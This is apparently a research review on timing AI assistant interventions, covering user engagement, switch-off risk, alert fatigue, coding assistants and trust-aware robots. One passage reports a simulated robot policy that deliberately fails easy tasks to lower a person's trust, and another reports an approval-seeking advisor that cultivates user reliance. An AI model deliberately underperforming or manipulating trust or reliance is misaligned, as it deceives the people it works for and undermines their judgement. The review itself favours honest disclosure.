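| Familiar α = 0.7 | 76.8% | 100% | 76.8% | 50.1% | 77.2% |
| Familiar α = 0.8 | 78.2% | 100% | 78.2% | 55.1% | 80.8% |
| Familiar α = 0.9 | 82.5% | 50% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 85.3% |
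| η = 0.1 | 87.0% | 50% | 80.9% | 65.1% | 89.5% |
| η = 0.5 | 86.4% | 50% | 84.9% | 65.1% | 89.5% |
| φ = 0.05 | 87.6% | 51% | 85.5% | 64.1% | 89.5% |
| φ = 0.3 | 81.7% | 50% | 79.0% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| φ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 49% | 76.9% | 65.3% | 89.5% |

The amount of advice is consistent with the derivation. The planned policy advises either at every step or at about half of them, which is the share of tasks that are unfamiliar. A policy that responded to engagement would probably produce some rates in between.

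By this calculation, the assistant should always advise when accuracy on familiar tasks is below 0.788, and stay silent on those tasks when it is higher. The published policy still advises at every step when accuracy is 0.80, slightly above that threshold. A short search would explain this, because the harm from redundant advice is spread over many later steps, and at 0.80 a search of fewer than ten steps misses enough of it to favour advising.

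Steyvers and Mayer do not give the depth of their search, but searching ten steps ahead would take a lot of computation. Each step has two possible actions and four possible observations, which makes more than a billion paths. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) bounds the error left by a limited search. Searching D steps ahead multiplies the worst error in the estimated value of later steps by γ to the power D, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, ten steps still leave 60% of that error, and reducing it to 10% takes 45 steps.

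The discount factor also affects when silence on familiar tasks becomes better than constant advice. The switch happens at a familiar-task accuracy of 0.79 with discounting and 0.73 without it. At an accuracy of 0.80, staying silent on familiar tasks leads to 80.8% right decisions in the long run, compared with 78.7% for constant advice. With discounting, the two policies are almost equally good at that accuracy because much of the gain from silence comes late.

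The accuracy figures fit less well. The equations reproduce every published score for constant advice to within about one percentage point, but the published score for the planned policy is 2.9 points below the calculated value at the defaults and 12.4 points below it at φ = 0.5. If the assistant sees each task before it decides, the switching rate should not affect its score. The simulated assistant may have chosen its advice based on the previous task. That would give 86.0% at the defaults, close to the published 86.6%, but 74.8% at φ = 0.5, where the published score is 77.1%, so a delay can be only part of the explanation.

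The discrepancy affects one of the paper's conclusions. Steyvers and Mayer expected planning to help most when tasks switch slowly, but found no clear support for this in their results. The equations imply that planning helps more when tasks switch quickly. Its advantage over constant advice should grow from about 3 points at φ = 0.05 to 12 points at φ = 0.5. When switching is fast, most unfamiliar tasks arrive soon after redundant advice on a familiar one, so a user worn down by that advice has less time to recover than during the long runs of unfamiliar tasks that slow switching produces.

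### When the level of engagement does matter

The result depends on benefit and harm both being proportional to engagement, and fairly small changes to the model break that.

One such change, which Steyvers and Mayer suggest as an extension, is that the user abandons the assistant permanently once engagement falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is θ = 0.2, unaided accuracy on the present task is 0.7, and one more task, an unfamiliar one, will follow. At θ = 0.8, advising raises expected accuracy by 0.24 now and lowers it by 0.12 on the next task, so the assistant should advise. At θ = 0.25, advising raises expected accuracy by only 0.075 now. If the advice is redundant, θ drops to 0.175 and the user leaves, which lowers expected accuracy on the next task by 0.12, so the assistant should stay silent. The task is the same in both cases, so the assistant needs an estimate of engagement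 to choose correctly.

Even so, the risk of losing a user does not always make it worthwhile to learn about them. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) models a platform that chooses how hard to push each user, such as how many notifications to send. The user leaves for good as soon as the push exceeds a hidden personal limit. Johari and Schmit prove that the best policy is to keep the push constant rather than increase it for as long as the user stays, because any harder push worth risking later with the users who remain is already worth risking at the start. When limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward equals the strength of the push, the best strength is 0.5, whatever the discount factor γ. If each user's limit instead changes at random at every step, the best policy is still constant but much gentler, about 0.18 with γ = 0.95, because every step risks losing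 the user again.

Adapting becomes worthwhile when users can show annoyance without leaving, for example by ignoring a notification. The best policy then tests for the user's limit but stops before the limit is known exactly, because eventually another test risks more than it could gain. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) covers a related case where users belong to several hidden types and may leave for good. In one of its examples, the best policy makes the same choices as a short-sighted one for 14 steps, then makes a different one.

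An explicit, fixed penalty for each intervention, which Steyvers and Mayer set out to avoid, would also give their assistant a reason to track engagement. If the penalty is 0.1, unaided accuracy is 0.3 and only the present task counts, advice is worth giving when 0.7θ exceeds 0.1, which means θ is above about 0.14. Below that, the user is too unlikely to listen.

The result also changes if redundant advice annoys only the users who attend to it. In the original model, even a user who ignores the advice loses engagement. Under the changed rule, the expected loss is ηαθ², which is small for a disengaged user and large for an engaged one. When a task with an unaided accuracy of 0.85 is followed by one last, unfamiliar task, the assistant in the original model should stay silent at every level of engagement. Under the changed rule, it should advise when θ is below 0.84 and stay silent above that,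 because a highly engaged user has more engagement to lose. The abandonment threshold produced the opposite pattern, so an assistant with the wrong model of annoyance could withhold advice from the wrong users.

*Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) describes a health-coaching simulator in which badly tailored messages raise the risk of disengagement, well-tailored ones lower it, and the study ends when the risk passes a threshold. Every message also increases habituation, which reduces the participant's extra walking. Habituation falls with every silence, so silence can restore the effect of later messages. In Steyvers and Mayer's model, by contrast, silence only avoids doing harm, and engagement recovers only when the user meets a task they would get wrong alone.

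Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, replace the proportional link between engagement and adherence with an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Engagement is a number x that can be negative or positive. If a recommendation lowers x by 0.5, a patient who would have adhered 50% of the time now adheres 38% of the time, while one who would have adhered 95% of the time still adheres 92%. The same drop in x therefore reduces adherence most in patients who are wavering. Patients report x in daily check-ins, so the planner needs no belief about it, but the best recommendation can depend on its value.

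Pulick and colleagues tested this on simulated patients, using data from a trial on reducing sitting at work. Simple rules that ignored the future did well enough for some types of patient, but planning helped considerably for others. In the worst cases, their algorithm fell short of the best possible policy by a third to a half as much as the next-best method did.

Advice can also increase a user's reliance. In Oberman (2026), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, an advisor's messages raise the share of the user's behaviour that follows its advice, in proportion to how much that share can still rise. If reliance does not fade, an advisor rewarded for approval does best to build reliance early and then stop, so the current level of reliance matters. In Oberman's worked example, the advisor never cultivates reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions.

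### Does silence preserve people's attention?

In Steyvers and Mayer's model, only redundant advice makes users disengage. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), which they cite, used health records to test two other possible causes. Clinicians might be overloaded by the amount and complexity of their work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or they might be desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. In either case, even necessary advice could wear a user down, whereas in the model it always raises engagement.

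An experiment with 455 people suggests that withholding advice can preserve attention, though perhaps only for some users. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave participants eight personal finance decisions and an AI adviser whose advice was always sound. One group received advice every time. The other group received no advice on two randomly chosen decisions among the third to sixth, and was told that the adviser gave advice only when its input was judged beneficial. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

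Among the roughly 30% of users who rated their own financial skill highest, 53.3% accepted the late advice if the adviser had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always spoken. Among the rest, 68.1% accepted it if the adviser had sometimes been silent and 73.4% if it had always spoken. The effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups in statistical terms, but the drop among the less confident users was not significant by itself.

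Changes over the session support the idea that occasional silence prevents a decline in how often people accept advice. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases in which self-rated experts had first chosen a wrong answer. Acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the assistant always gave advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% when it was occasionally silent.

The details fit the engagement rules less well. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they could not tell redundant advice from necessary advice with any certainty. The adviser chose its silences at random, so it did not reserve them for people who needed no help. And participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to silence, while their opinion of their own skill did. (The group with constant advice also had a slightly odd experience. On two decisions the adviser recommended a particular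 good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one.)

The model needs another term if silence does discourage less confident users. If each silence removes a fixed fraction of engagement, the loss is again proportional to θ, so the best policy would still not depend on the current level of engagement. But it would advise on more tasks, and the assistant would need information about both users' actual skill and how skilled they think they are.

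In the original model, the assistant mainly needs to predict whether the user would succeed alone, which current AI systems have trouble doing in time. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four language models acted as teachers. Each watched a simulated student, a smaller language model, reason through 1,500 problems and could interrupt once per problem. They interrupted on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. One of them, GPT-5.2, interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone.

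When Teo and colleagues instead showed the teachers the student's whole attempt and whether the answer was right, the overall rate fell to 54%, and to below 3% on problems the student had solved alone. The teachers almost always held back when they could see that help was unnecessary. A real assistant has to decide before the outcome is known, so it needs an estimate of α for this user and this task.

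## When do people switch an assistant off, and how should it plan for that?

In the model so far, a user who tires of advice follows it less often, but starts listening again after meeting a task they cannot manage alone. Many real assistants can also be switched off, and then they cannot help, however hard the next task is, until the user turns them back on. A planner therefore also needs the probability that an intervention makes the user switch the assistant off, and the probability that the user later switches it back on.

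### An experiment with an annoying assistant

Mayer and Steyvers, in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, studied both decisions with a deliberately annoying assistant. Their 198 participants watched moving grids and judged which column produced the most black squares. Each person did 40 trials, ten at each of four difficulty levels, ordered from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The target column's rate differed from the others by 30% on the easiest trials and by 1% on the hardest. A control group worked alone, another group could ask for help, and the rest received unprompted pop-ups on either every trial, a random half of trials, or the hardest half.

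The help was right 80% of the time, but participants who asked for it waited 12 seconds. A pop-up blocked the answer buttons for 6 seconds, even for participants who had no use for it, and those who wanted the advice then waited another 6 seconds for it to load.

Mayer and Steyvers measured productivity in correct decisions per minute, so these delays reduce the assistant's measured benefit. For example, someone who gets two decisions right per minute working alone would average 0.4 correct decisions in the 12 seconds spent waiting for advice. Following advice that is 80% accurate therefore raises productivity only if the person's own accuracy on that trial is below 40%. Ignoring a pop-up still takes up time in which they would average 0.2 correct decisions.

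The groups with an assistant were less productive than the control group. Mayer and Steyvers calculate that participants would have done significantly better than the control group if they had used the assistant only when it raised productivity. Instead, they took too much advice on easy trials and too little on hard ones.

People often ask for help at the wrong time, so it is risky for an assistant simply to wait for a request. But an assistant that speaks up without being asked may soon be switched off. *Walking the Line*, an abstract published with *Beyond Accuracy*, gives this dilemma as the reason for planning interventions with a POMDP.

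### What predicted the switch

Participants were more likely to turn the assistant off when it had recently shown them many pop-ups, and more likely to turn it back on when trials were hard. The evidence on pop-ups is clearest in the group that received them at random, because chance determined their spacing. In the group that received them on the hardest half of trials, frequent pop-ups coincided with difficult trials, so their effects are harder to separate.

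Mayer and Steyvers fitted a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of such predictors into a probability. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.82, which means that, given a random occasion when the event happened and a random one when it did not, the model gave the first a higher risk about 82% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The model allows for differences between participants, so it may do less well with a new user whose habits are still unknown.

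In his July 2026 abstract, Mayer describes an experiment with pop-ups on every trial, on a random subset or on a "complementary" subset. Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead people to switch it off, and they were slow to switch it back on even when it would clearly have helped. So difficulty may well raise the chance that people switch advice back on, but that chance is low to begin with.

Mayer puts the fitted model of these decisions inside a POMDP. Before each trial, a planner can use it to predict what the user would do after a pop-up and after silence. The abstract gives no results for the resulting policies. As of early December 2026, no full paper has appeared, and nobody has published a test of such a policy on people.

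### What a switch-off costs

A small model shows how much the chance of re-enabling the assistant matters. The model was made for this report and is not fitted to the experiment.

At each step the assistant has one chance to help, worth g, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The assistant sees g before deciding whether to intervene. Each time it intervenes, the user switches it off with probability q = 0.1. While it is off it achieves nothing, and at each step the user switches it back on with probability r. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

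Let V_on and V_off be the expected future value at the start of a step, before g is known, with the assistant on and off. Staying silent is worth γV_on. Speaking is worth

$$g+\gamma\big[(1-q)V_{on}+qV_{off}\big]$$

Speaking is therefore better when g exceeds a threshold c, which is the discounted loss from a switch-off times its probability:

$$c=\gamma q\,(V_{on}-V_{off})$$

To find that loss, start from silence, which is always available. Speaking adds g − c whenever g is above c, and averaged over all values of g this comes to (1 − c)²/2. So

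$$V_{on}=\gamma V_{on}+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2,\qquad V_{off}=\gamma\big[rV_{on}+(1-r)V_{off}\big]$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the difference between the two values, and putting that into the formula for c leaves one equation to solve:

$$c=\frac{\gamma q\,(1-c)^2}{2(1-\gamma+\gamma r)}$$

The last column below compares the resulting policy with an assistant that always speaks when it is on.

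| Chance of re-enabling per step | Speak only if g exceeds | Share of chances used while on | Gain over always speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 92% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 79% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 68% | 10% |
| 0 (never) | 0.37 | 63% | 14% |

If users come back quickly, the assistant can almost ignore the risk of being switched off. If they come back with probability 0.02 per step, the threshold is already close to the one for users who never return. Such users stay away for 50 steps on average, while a discount factor of 0.95 gives the assistant an effective horizon of only 20 steps. The slow re-enabling Mayer describes could therefore be nearly as harmful as losing the user permanently, but that depends on the rate, which the abstract does not give.

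The assistant should use 63% of its chances even when a switch-off is permanent, for the same reason that permanent silence was never worthwhile in the engagement model.

The model treats every intervention as equally risky, but the experiment suggests otherwise. Suppose the risk of being switched off is 0.05 if the assistant was silent at the previous step and 0.15 if it has just spoken, and that users never return. The same method then gives a threshold of 0.35 after silence and 0.73 after an intervention. An assistant that has just interrupted should wait for something much more valuable before interrupting again, both because the immediate risk is higher and because staying silent lowers the risk.

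The probabilities also have to be right, and a good AUC does not guarantee that. If a fitted model halved every switch-off risk, it would still rank all occasions in the same order, so its AUC would not change. But with users who never return, the assistant would use a threshold of 0.26 instead of 0.37.

There is one more simplification, and it favours the assistant. In these equations a switch-off is always a loss, because the help is never worth less than nothing. A person who turns off the slow assistant in the experiment before a run of easy trials is making a sensible choice. (The off-switch problem, which Steyvers and Mayer compare with their own framework, concerns how to build systems that leave people free to make that choice.)

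### Evidence from medical alerts

Hospitals and clinics had this problem long before language models. Ancker and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians received between 2010 and 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per patient visit.

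If that relationship were causal, extra reminders would soon stop being useful. Going from two reminders per visit to three would raise the number accepted by only 5%, and a fourth would lower it. The number accepted would peak at about 2.8 reminders per visit, and the median clinician received 3.2. These estimates are extrapolated from the published 30%, and Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians instead of changing the number of reminders for the same ones. Clinicians with many reminders may also have had more complicated patients, although the analysis partly adjusted for this.

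Acceptance was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians overrode later repeats of a reminder 87.9% of the time if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. Fatigue may not be the cause, since a reminder that did not suit a patient in March will often not suit the same patient in June. Either way, a planner should expect little from repeating an intervention that the user has already turned down.

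Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians stopped responding to a reminder just because it had been in use for a while. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and patients could make it unnecessary by getting vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the paper cites an earlier study in which responses to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. It also cites a systematic review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. This evidence is not enough to determine which kind of fatigue a response model should include.

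The financial advice experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues gives some support to the overload explanation. Occasional silence made self-rated experts more receptive to later advice. This effect was associated with a lower reported mental burden, which fits the idea that weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement takes effort. Participants rated the burden after making their decisions, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. But if this explanation is right, even correct and relevant advice uses up some of the user's patience.

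Medical staff sometimes deliberately disable or avoid alarms because earlier experience has exhausted the nurses. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on hospital monitoring, found this in some of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Of those 48 studies, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and 4 mixed effects. These counts do not measure how large the effects were or how often staff disabled alarms.

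People can also stop using an assistant without switching it off. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts because they no longer relied on them. An assistant that detects only explicit switch-offs would count these people as active users.

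### Unprompted help for programmers

More recent evidence comes from programming tools, and several of the studies are randomised. *Need Help?* (2024) gave 65 students two 20-minute coding sessions, one with an ordinary chat assistant and one with an assistant that also made suggestions unasked. The second assistant had three versions. Two waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and one of these could also preview a change in the user's code. The third, called Persistent Suggest, waited only 5 seconds and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three.

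| Version | Increase in test cases passed | Preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 18% | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | 12% | 47% |

All three versions improved the students' work, and the differences in improvement were within the margin of error. The differences in preference were larger than the margin of error. Users of the persistent version called it distracting and annoying, and people across the groups asked for a way to turn suggestions off or make them less frequent. The study offered no off switch because its purpose was to observe people using the suggestions.

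If participants could have turned the suggestions off, the persistent version might have looked much worse. If everyone who preferred ordinary chat had done so, and the others had gained as much as the average participant, the overall improvement would have been about 16% for Suggest and 5% for Persistent Suggest. A trial that forces people to keep an assistant on can overstate the benefit of frequent interventions.

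The timing of an assistant's offers matters as well as their frequency. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, 2026) studied professional developers who used an assistant in their normal work for five days. The assistant offered to review code after a developer committed it (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history), and developers took up 52% of these 155 offers. It also offered further help when a developer had just declined an edit by the AI. Developers dismissed 62% of those 39 offers and took up 31%, and one developer compared them to advertising. People who have just declined an edit probably won't welcome another offer, even if they still have a problem to solve.

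Kuo and colleagues found that these rates stayed stable over the five days and concluded that repeated exposure did not make the offers after commits less useful. But the number of active users fell from 18 to 8 over those days. Suppose half the users take up 70% of offers and half take up 30%, so the average is 50%. If the less interested half leaves, the average should rise to 70%, so an average that stays at 50% would mean that the remaining users had become less interested. However, people may have left for reasons unrelated to the assistant, in which case the stable rate would support the researchers' conclusion. To tell which explanation is right, they would need to follow each user separately instead of using group averages, but their usage data were anonymous.

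An assistant can annoy people less by holding back the suggestions they are least likely to want. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that does this by using typing speed, recent actions and other signals to predict whether a developer will accept a completion. In live tests on three programming languages, the filter raised the share of shown completions that developers accepted by 33% to 48%. The share they explicitly cancelled, for example by pressing Escape, fell by 16% to 37%, though only the fall for Java was statistically significant.

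The share of code that came from completions also fell, by 10% to 14%. None of these drops was statistically significant, but each group had only 62 to 151 users, and the estimates were all in the same direction. Similarly, in the switch-off model, an assistant with a threshold of 0.37 gives up 14% of the help it could provide while it is on. This is worthwhile only if the silence keeps it switched on for longer, which the JetBrains tests did not measure.

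Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a randomised test of the remedy Ancker and colleagues had proposed for clinics, which was to stop repeating what people have already ignored. In Copilot, a suggestion that a developer had ignored could reappear in a different visual form. Preventing this reduced dismissals per user by 22.4%, with no significant change in the number of suggestions accepted, which suggests that the repeats were mostly a nuisance.

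Yet the developers were no more likely to keep using the suggestions. Microsoft tracks the proportion of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days, which changed by −0.6% (95% confidence interval −3.0% to +1.9%). In another Microsoft test, a new model increased dismissals by 12%, but this proportion did not fall significantly. The new model was also faster, which may have offset some of the annoyance.

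One possible explanation is that unwanted suggestions in a code editor are so easy to dismiss that they seldom make anyone stop using the assistant. Copilot's users dismiss only about 2% of the suggestions that appear as grey text at or near the cursor, and 5% to 7% of those shown more prominently. A pop-up that blocks the answer buttons for 6 seconds is a much bigger nuisance. The other possible explanation is that the tests were too short. Microsoft ran its experiments for 5 to 14 days, so a developer who got fed up after a month would still have counted as a regular user.

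No study has yet compared timing policies for coding agents by whether users keep them on. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) proposes comparing three: showing every problem the agent detects, showing problems only after the developer has been idle for a while, and showing them only when a learned estimate of how disruptive an interruption would be is low enough. The paper warns against treating every dismissal as proof that an alert was wrong. Developers in the study by Kuo and colleagues also said they often rejected a suggestion because they were moving to another task. A trial of these policies would supply the two probabilities a planner needs only if it included a working off switch and ran long enough to record when people turn the agent back on.

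## What other timing rules come out of these models?

So far, the assistant has stayed silent because speaking can reduce the user's engagement or get the assistant switched off. Other assumptions about the user lead to other rules, and this section covers four: speaking only at critical moments, building trust before attempting anything risky, leaving gaps between interventions, and giving scarce interventions to the users whose future they improve most.

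### Advise only at critical moments

Users may dislike hearing advice at every step, even if it never changes their habits or adherence. Chen and colleagues model this by subtracting a fixed penalty β from the reward for each piece of advice. The assistant then stays silent when the user is unlikely to listen or would do well alone, as in the earlier example with a fixed penalty.

When one decision leads to another, the gain from advice includes its later effects. Chen and colleagues prove that if the best policy under the penalty gives advice in some state, then advising there and acting optimally afterwards gains at least β over never advising again, before subtracting any penalties. The assistant can always stop advising and incur no further penalty, so advising is optimal only if this gain is at least β plus any later penalties. Later penalties cannot be negative, so the gain is at least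 β.

The converse does not hold. Suppose two decisions remain, and advice would add 0.05 to the expected reward of the first and 0.5 to that of the second. Advising on both gains 0.55 over never advising, well above a β of 0.3, but nearly all of that gain comes from the second decision, so the assistant should stay silent on the first. To find this out, it must compare advising now with staying silent now, assuming it follows the best policy afterwards in both cases.

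Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a version of Flappy Bird in which a player steers a bird through a grid to collect stars and avoid walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second mostly walls, and the third both. One simulated player chased stars and another avoided walls. With β = 0.3, the assistant advised each player almost only where that player's habits were weak, which was in the second and third parts for the star-chaser and the first and third for the wall-avoider.

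Few users could say what β should be, so Chen and colleagues also let the user set a budget, such as at most five pieces of advice per session. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within the budget on average, though a single session can still exceed it. β becomes the penalty that keeps the average within the budget. Their method explores once and can then compute a policy for any β or budget. This requires more data, since the number of sessions needed grows with up to the fifth power of session length, compared with the cube for a method that learns only the best policy without a penalty.

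This rule's weakness is that the tenth interruption in an hour carries the same penalty as the first. The modelled user never tires of interruptions, so β has to cover every kind of annoyance.

### When the best advice is not the best decision

Even if advice carries no penalty, the assistant may have to change what it recommends. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a user who follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise acts out of habit. (This is the second of the two meanings of adherence distinguished earlier, since habit may lead to the same action as the advice.)

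Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example has a familiar route and a new one. The familiar route leads to a reward of 1 at every step from the third onwards. The new route gives an extra reward of 0.1 on the way, but leads to the same place only if the user chooses correctly at a second decision point. The user's habitual choice there is wrong and leads to a loss of 1 at every later step. They compare the new route to a newly introduced treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

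With a discount factor of 0.5, the familiar route is worth 0.5 and the new route, followed perfectly, is worth 0.55. Suppose the user's adherence, θ, is 0.8. If the assistant recommends the new route, the user takes it 80% of the time, and then makes the wrong second choice 20% of the time. The expected value is 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.38, well below the 0.5 the user would get without advice. The new route is worth recommending only if θ is above 0.95.

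Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that for any adherence θ below 1, there are problems in which recommending the best decisions does worse than the user's habits by an arbitrarily large amount. If the planner knows θ and the user's habits, however, it can choose recommendations that never do worse than those habits. Finding them is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process, because the planner only needs to replace the effect of each action with the effect of recommending it.

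In a simulated maintenance problem, an operator by habit never repairs a machine. The policy that is best under full adherence was still the best advice when adherence was at least 0.88. Below that, ignoring partial adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return. The loss reached only about 4% for an operator with better habits.

None of this matters if the user faces a series of unrelated cases, because a choice in one case then has no effect on the next. The assistant should simply recommend the best decision, however likely the user is to follow it. But in a treatment plan or a long project, an assistant should not start the user on a course of action unless it expects them to follow the later steps too.

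Some field evidence suggests that fitting advice to the user helps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study in Alibaba's warehouses, where workers often overruled the recommended box sizes. Changing the recommendations that workers were likely to overrule cut overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The adjustment was ad hoc, though, so the study did not test this planning method.

### Build trust first

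Adherence is fixed in both of these models. If it grows when the assistant does well, the order of interventions starts to matter.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied this with a robot that helps a person clear a table. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied adherence.) The table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or take over. The team's reward depends on the object and on what happens:

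| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden state is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust tends to rise when the robot succeeds and fall when it fails. Trust also determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, and so whether they let it continue.

The model of the person's choice shows why the robot should start with the bottles. It calculates the probability that the person lets the robot continue by applying a logistic curve to the expected reward of doing so. If the person thinks the robot has a 60% chance of moving the glass successfully, the expected reward is −1.8 and the probability is 14%. If they think it has a 90% chance, the expected reward is +1.8 and the probability is 86%. For a bottle, the same increase in confidence raises that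 probability only from 65% to 71%. Low trust therefore does little harm while the robot moves bottles, and each success makes the person more willing to let it move the glass.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues learned the model from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. They then compared a trust-aware robot, which planned with the model and moved the bottles first and the glass last, with one that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. Among 201 online participants, takeovers of the can were 54% less common with the trust-aware robot, and takeovers of the glass were 31% less common. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot, nobody took over the can from the trust-aware robot, and takeovers of the glass were 71% less common. The human-robot team earned a significantly higher reward with the trust-aware robot in both experiments.

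Participants' average trust developed in much the same way with both robots. The first robot did better because it moved the risky objects later, when trust was already higher.

The experiments support the order of actions more strongly than the model. A model in which trust has no effect fitted people's choices almost as well. The trust model's log-likelihood was 3.0 higher, but it has at least three more parameters, so a standard correction for model size (the Akaike criterion) cancels the advantage. The robot also never failed in these experiments, so gaining trust could only help.

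Too much trust is a problem when the robot is likely to fail. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues computed what the robot should do if it would drop the glass 90% of the time. An attempt then has an expected reward of −7.8, so the person ought to take over. They gave the robot the option of failing on purpose and reduced the reward for success with the bottles. The best policy starts with the can, to see whether the person steps in. If they don't, the robot infers that they trust it too much, deliberately fails with the bottles, and only then reaches for the glass. In simulation, this policy averaged a reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust.

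The researchers did not test deliberate failure on people. They considered it because the robot arm could not speak. An assistant that can use language should instead say that it will probably drop the glass, which is honest and doesn't require failing easy tasks on purpose.

Help with easy tasks can build trust if it is useful, as when moving a bottle saves the person some effort. This doesn't contradict Steyvers and Mayer's model, in which help with easy tasks wears the user out, because that help only tells users what they already know. To earn trust, an assistant should look for tasks where failure would do little harm and success would still be welcome.

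Later work keeps the same structure. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), trust depends on how the robot handles incidents along its route and on whether the person takes over. A single number is a crude summary of trust, since someone may reasonably trust a robot to handle bottles but not glasses.

### Leave time for recovery

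A user may also respond less to a message because they have seen it too often. If the message regains its effect after a break, the assistant has a reason to leave gaps between messages even when every message is useful.

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, model this as a bandit problem, in which a planner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards and learns from the results. Each action has a strength x that falls when the planner uses it and recovers when the planner does not. A simple version, with numbers invented for this example, is

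$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+0.5-0.4\,m_t$$

where m is 1 on days when the assistant sends the message and 0 on other days. The effect of a message equals x on the day it arrives, and x starts at 1. After a message, a strength of 1 falls to 0.6. A day of rest then brings it back to 0.8.

| Schedule | Effect of the first four messages | Messages in 30 days | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1.00, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 | 30 | 7.6 |
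| Every second day | 1.00, 0.80, 0.75, 0.74 | 15 | 11.4 |
| Every third day | 1.00, 0.90, 0.89, 0.89 | 10 | 9.0 |

Sending a message every second day eventually achieves about 50% more than sending one every day, with half as many messages. After six days, daily messages are still slightly ahead, with a total of 2.8 against 2.6, because they use up the initial novelty faster, so a six-day trial would lead to the wrong choice of schedule.

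If there are two kinds of message and each tires the user separately, the assistant can alternate between them. It then sends a message every day but each kind only every other day, and the total doubles to 22.7. But if messages of any kind tire the user, alternating doesn't help, and the user recovers only on days without messages. A modeller has to decide whether each kind of message has its own strength or all messages share one.

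Mintz and colleagues gave each kind of message its own strength. They built simulated patients using data from a trial of a weight-loss app, which had sent participants daily messages in five categories, such as knowledge and social support. Across 1,000 simulated daily messages, the patients walked about 1,000 more steps a day with their algorithm than with the next best one. The simulated patients tired of messages and recovered in the way the algorithm assumed, so the result shows how much the method could gain if the model is right.

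At each step, their algorithm picks the message whose immediate effect could plausibly be the largest, given the data so far. It does not plan rests, so it stops sending an overused message only when another one looks better. With one message and the option of silence, a rule like this would send the message every day in the example above, since the message's effect never reaches zero, whereas the 11.4 comes from taking later effects into account.

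Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) include the option of sending nothing in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*. They fitted their model to a trial on workplace sitting, in which an app could send nothing, suggest standing up or suggest a short walk every 30 minutes. In simulations of 1,000 decisions, or about 62 working days, their new algorithm added nearly one minute of standing per half hour compared with the next best. It performed similarly to the earlier algorithm by Mintz and colleagues, so the extra minute is probably an advantage over methods that ignore habituation.

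An assistant with an adaptive schedule can also give up on a message that did badly early on, and then it gets no more data about that message. Li and colleagues therefore keep the probability of choosing each option, including silence, above a minimum. In a simulated trial with 15 participants, this minimum raised the chance of detecting a real difference between messages to more than 90%.

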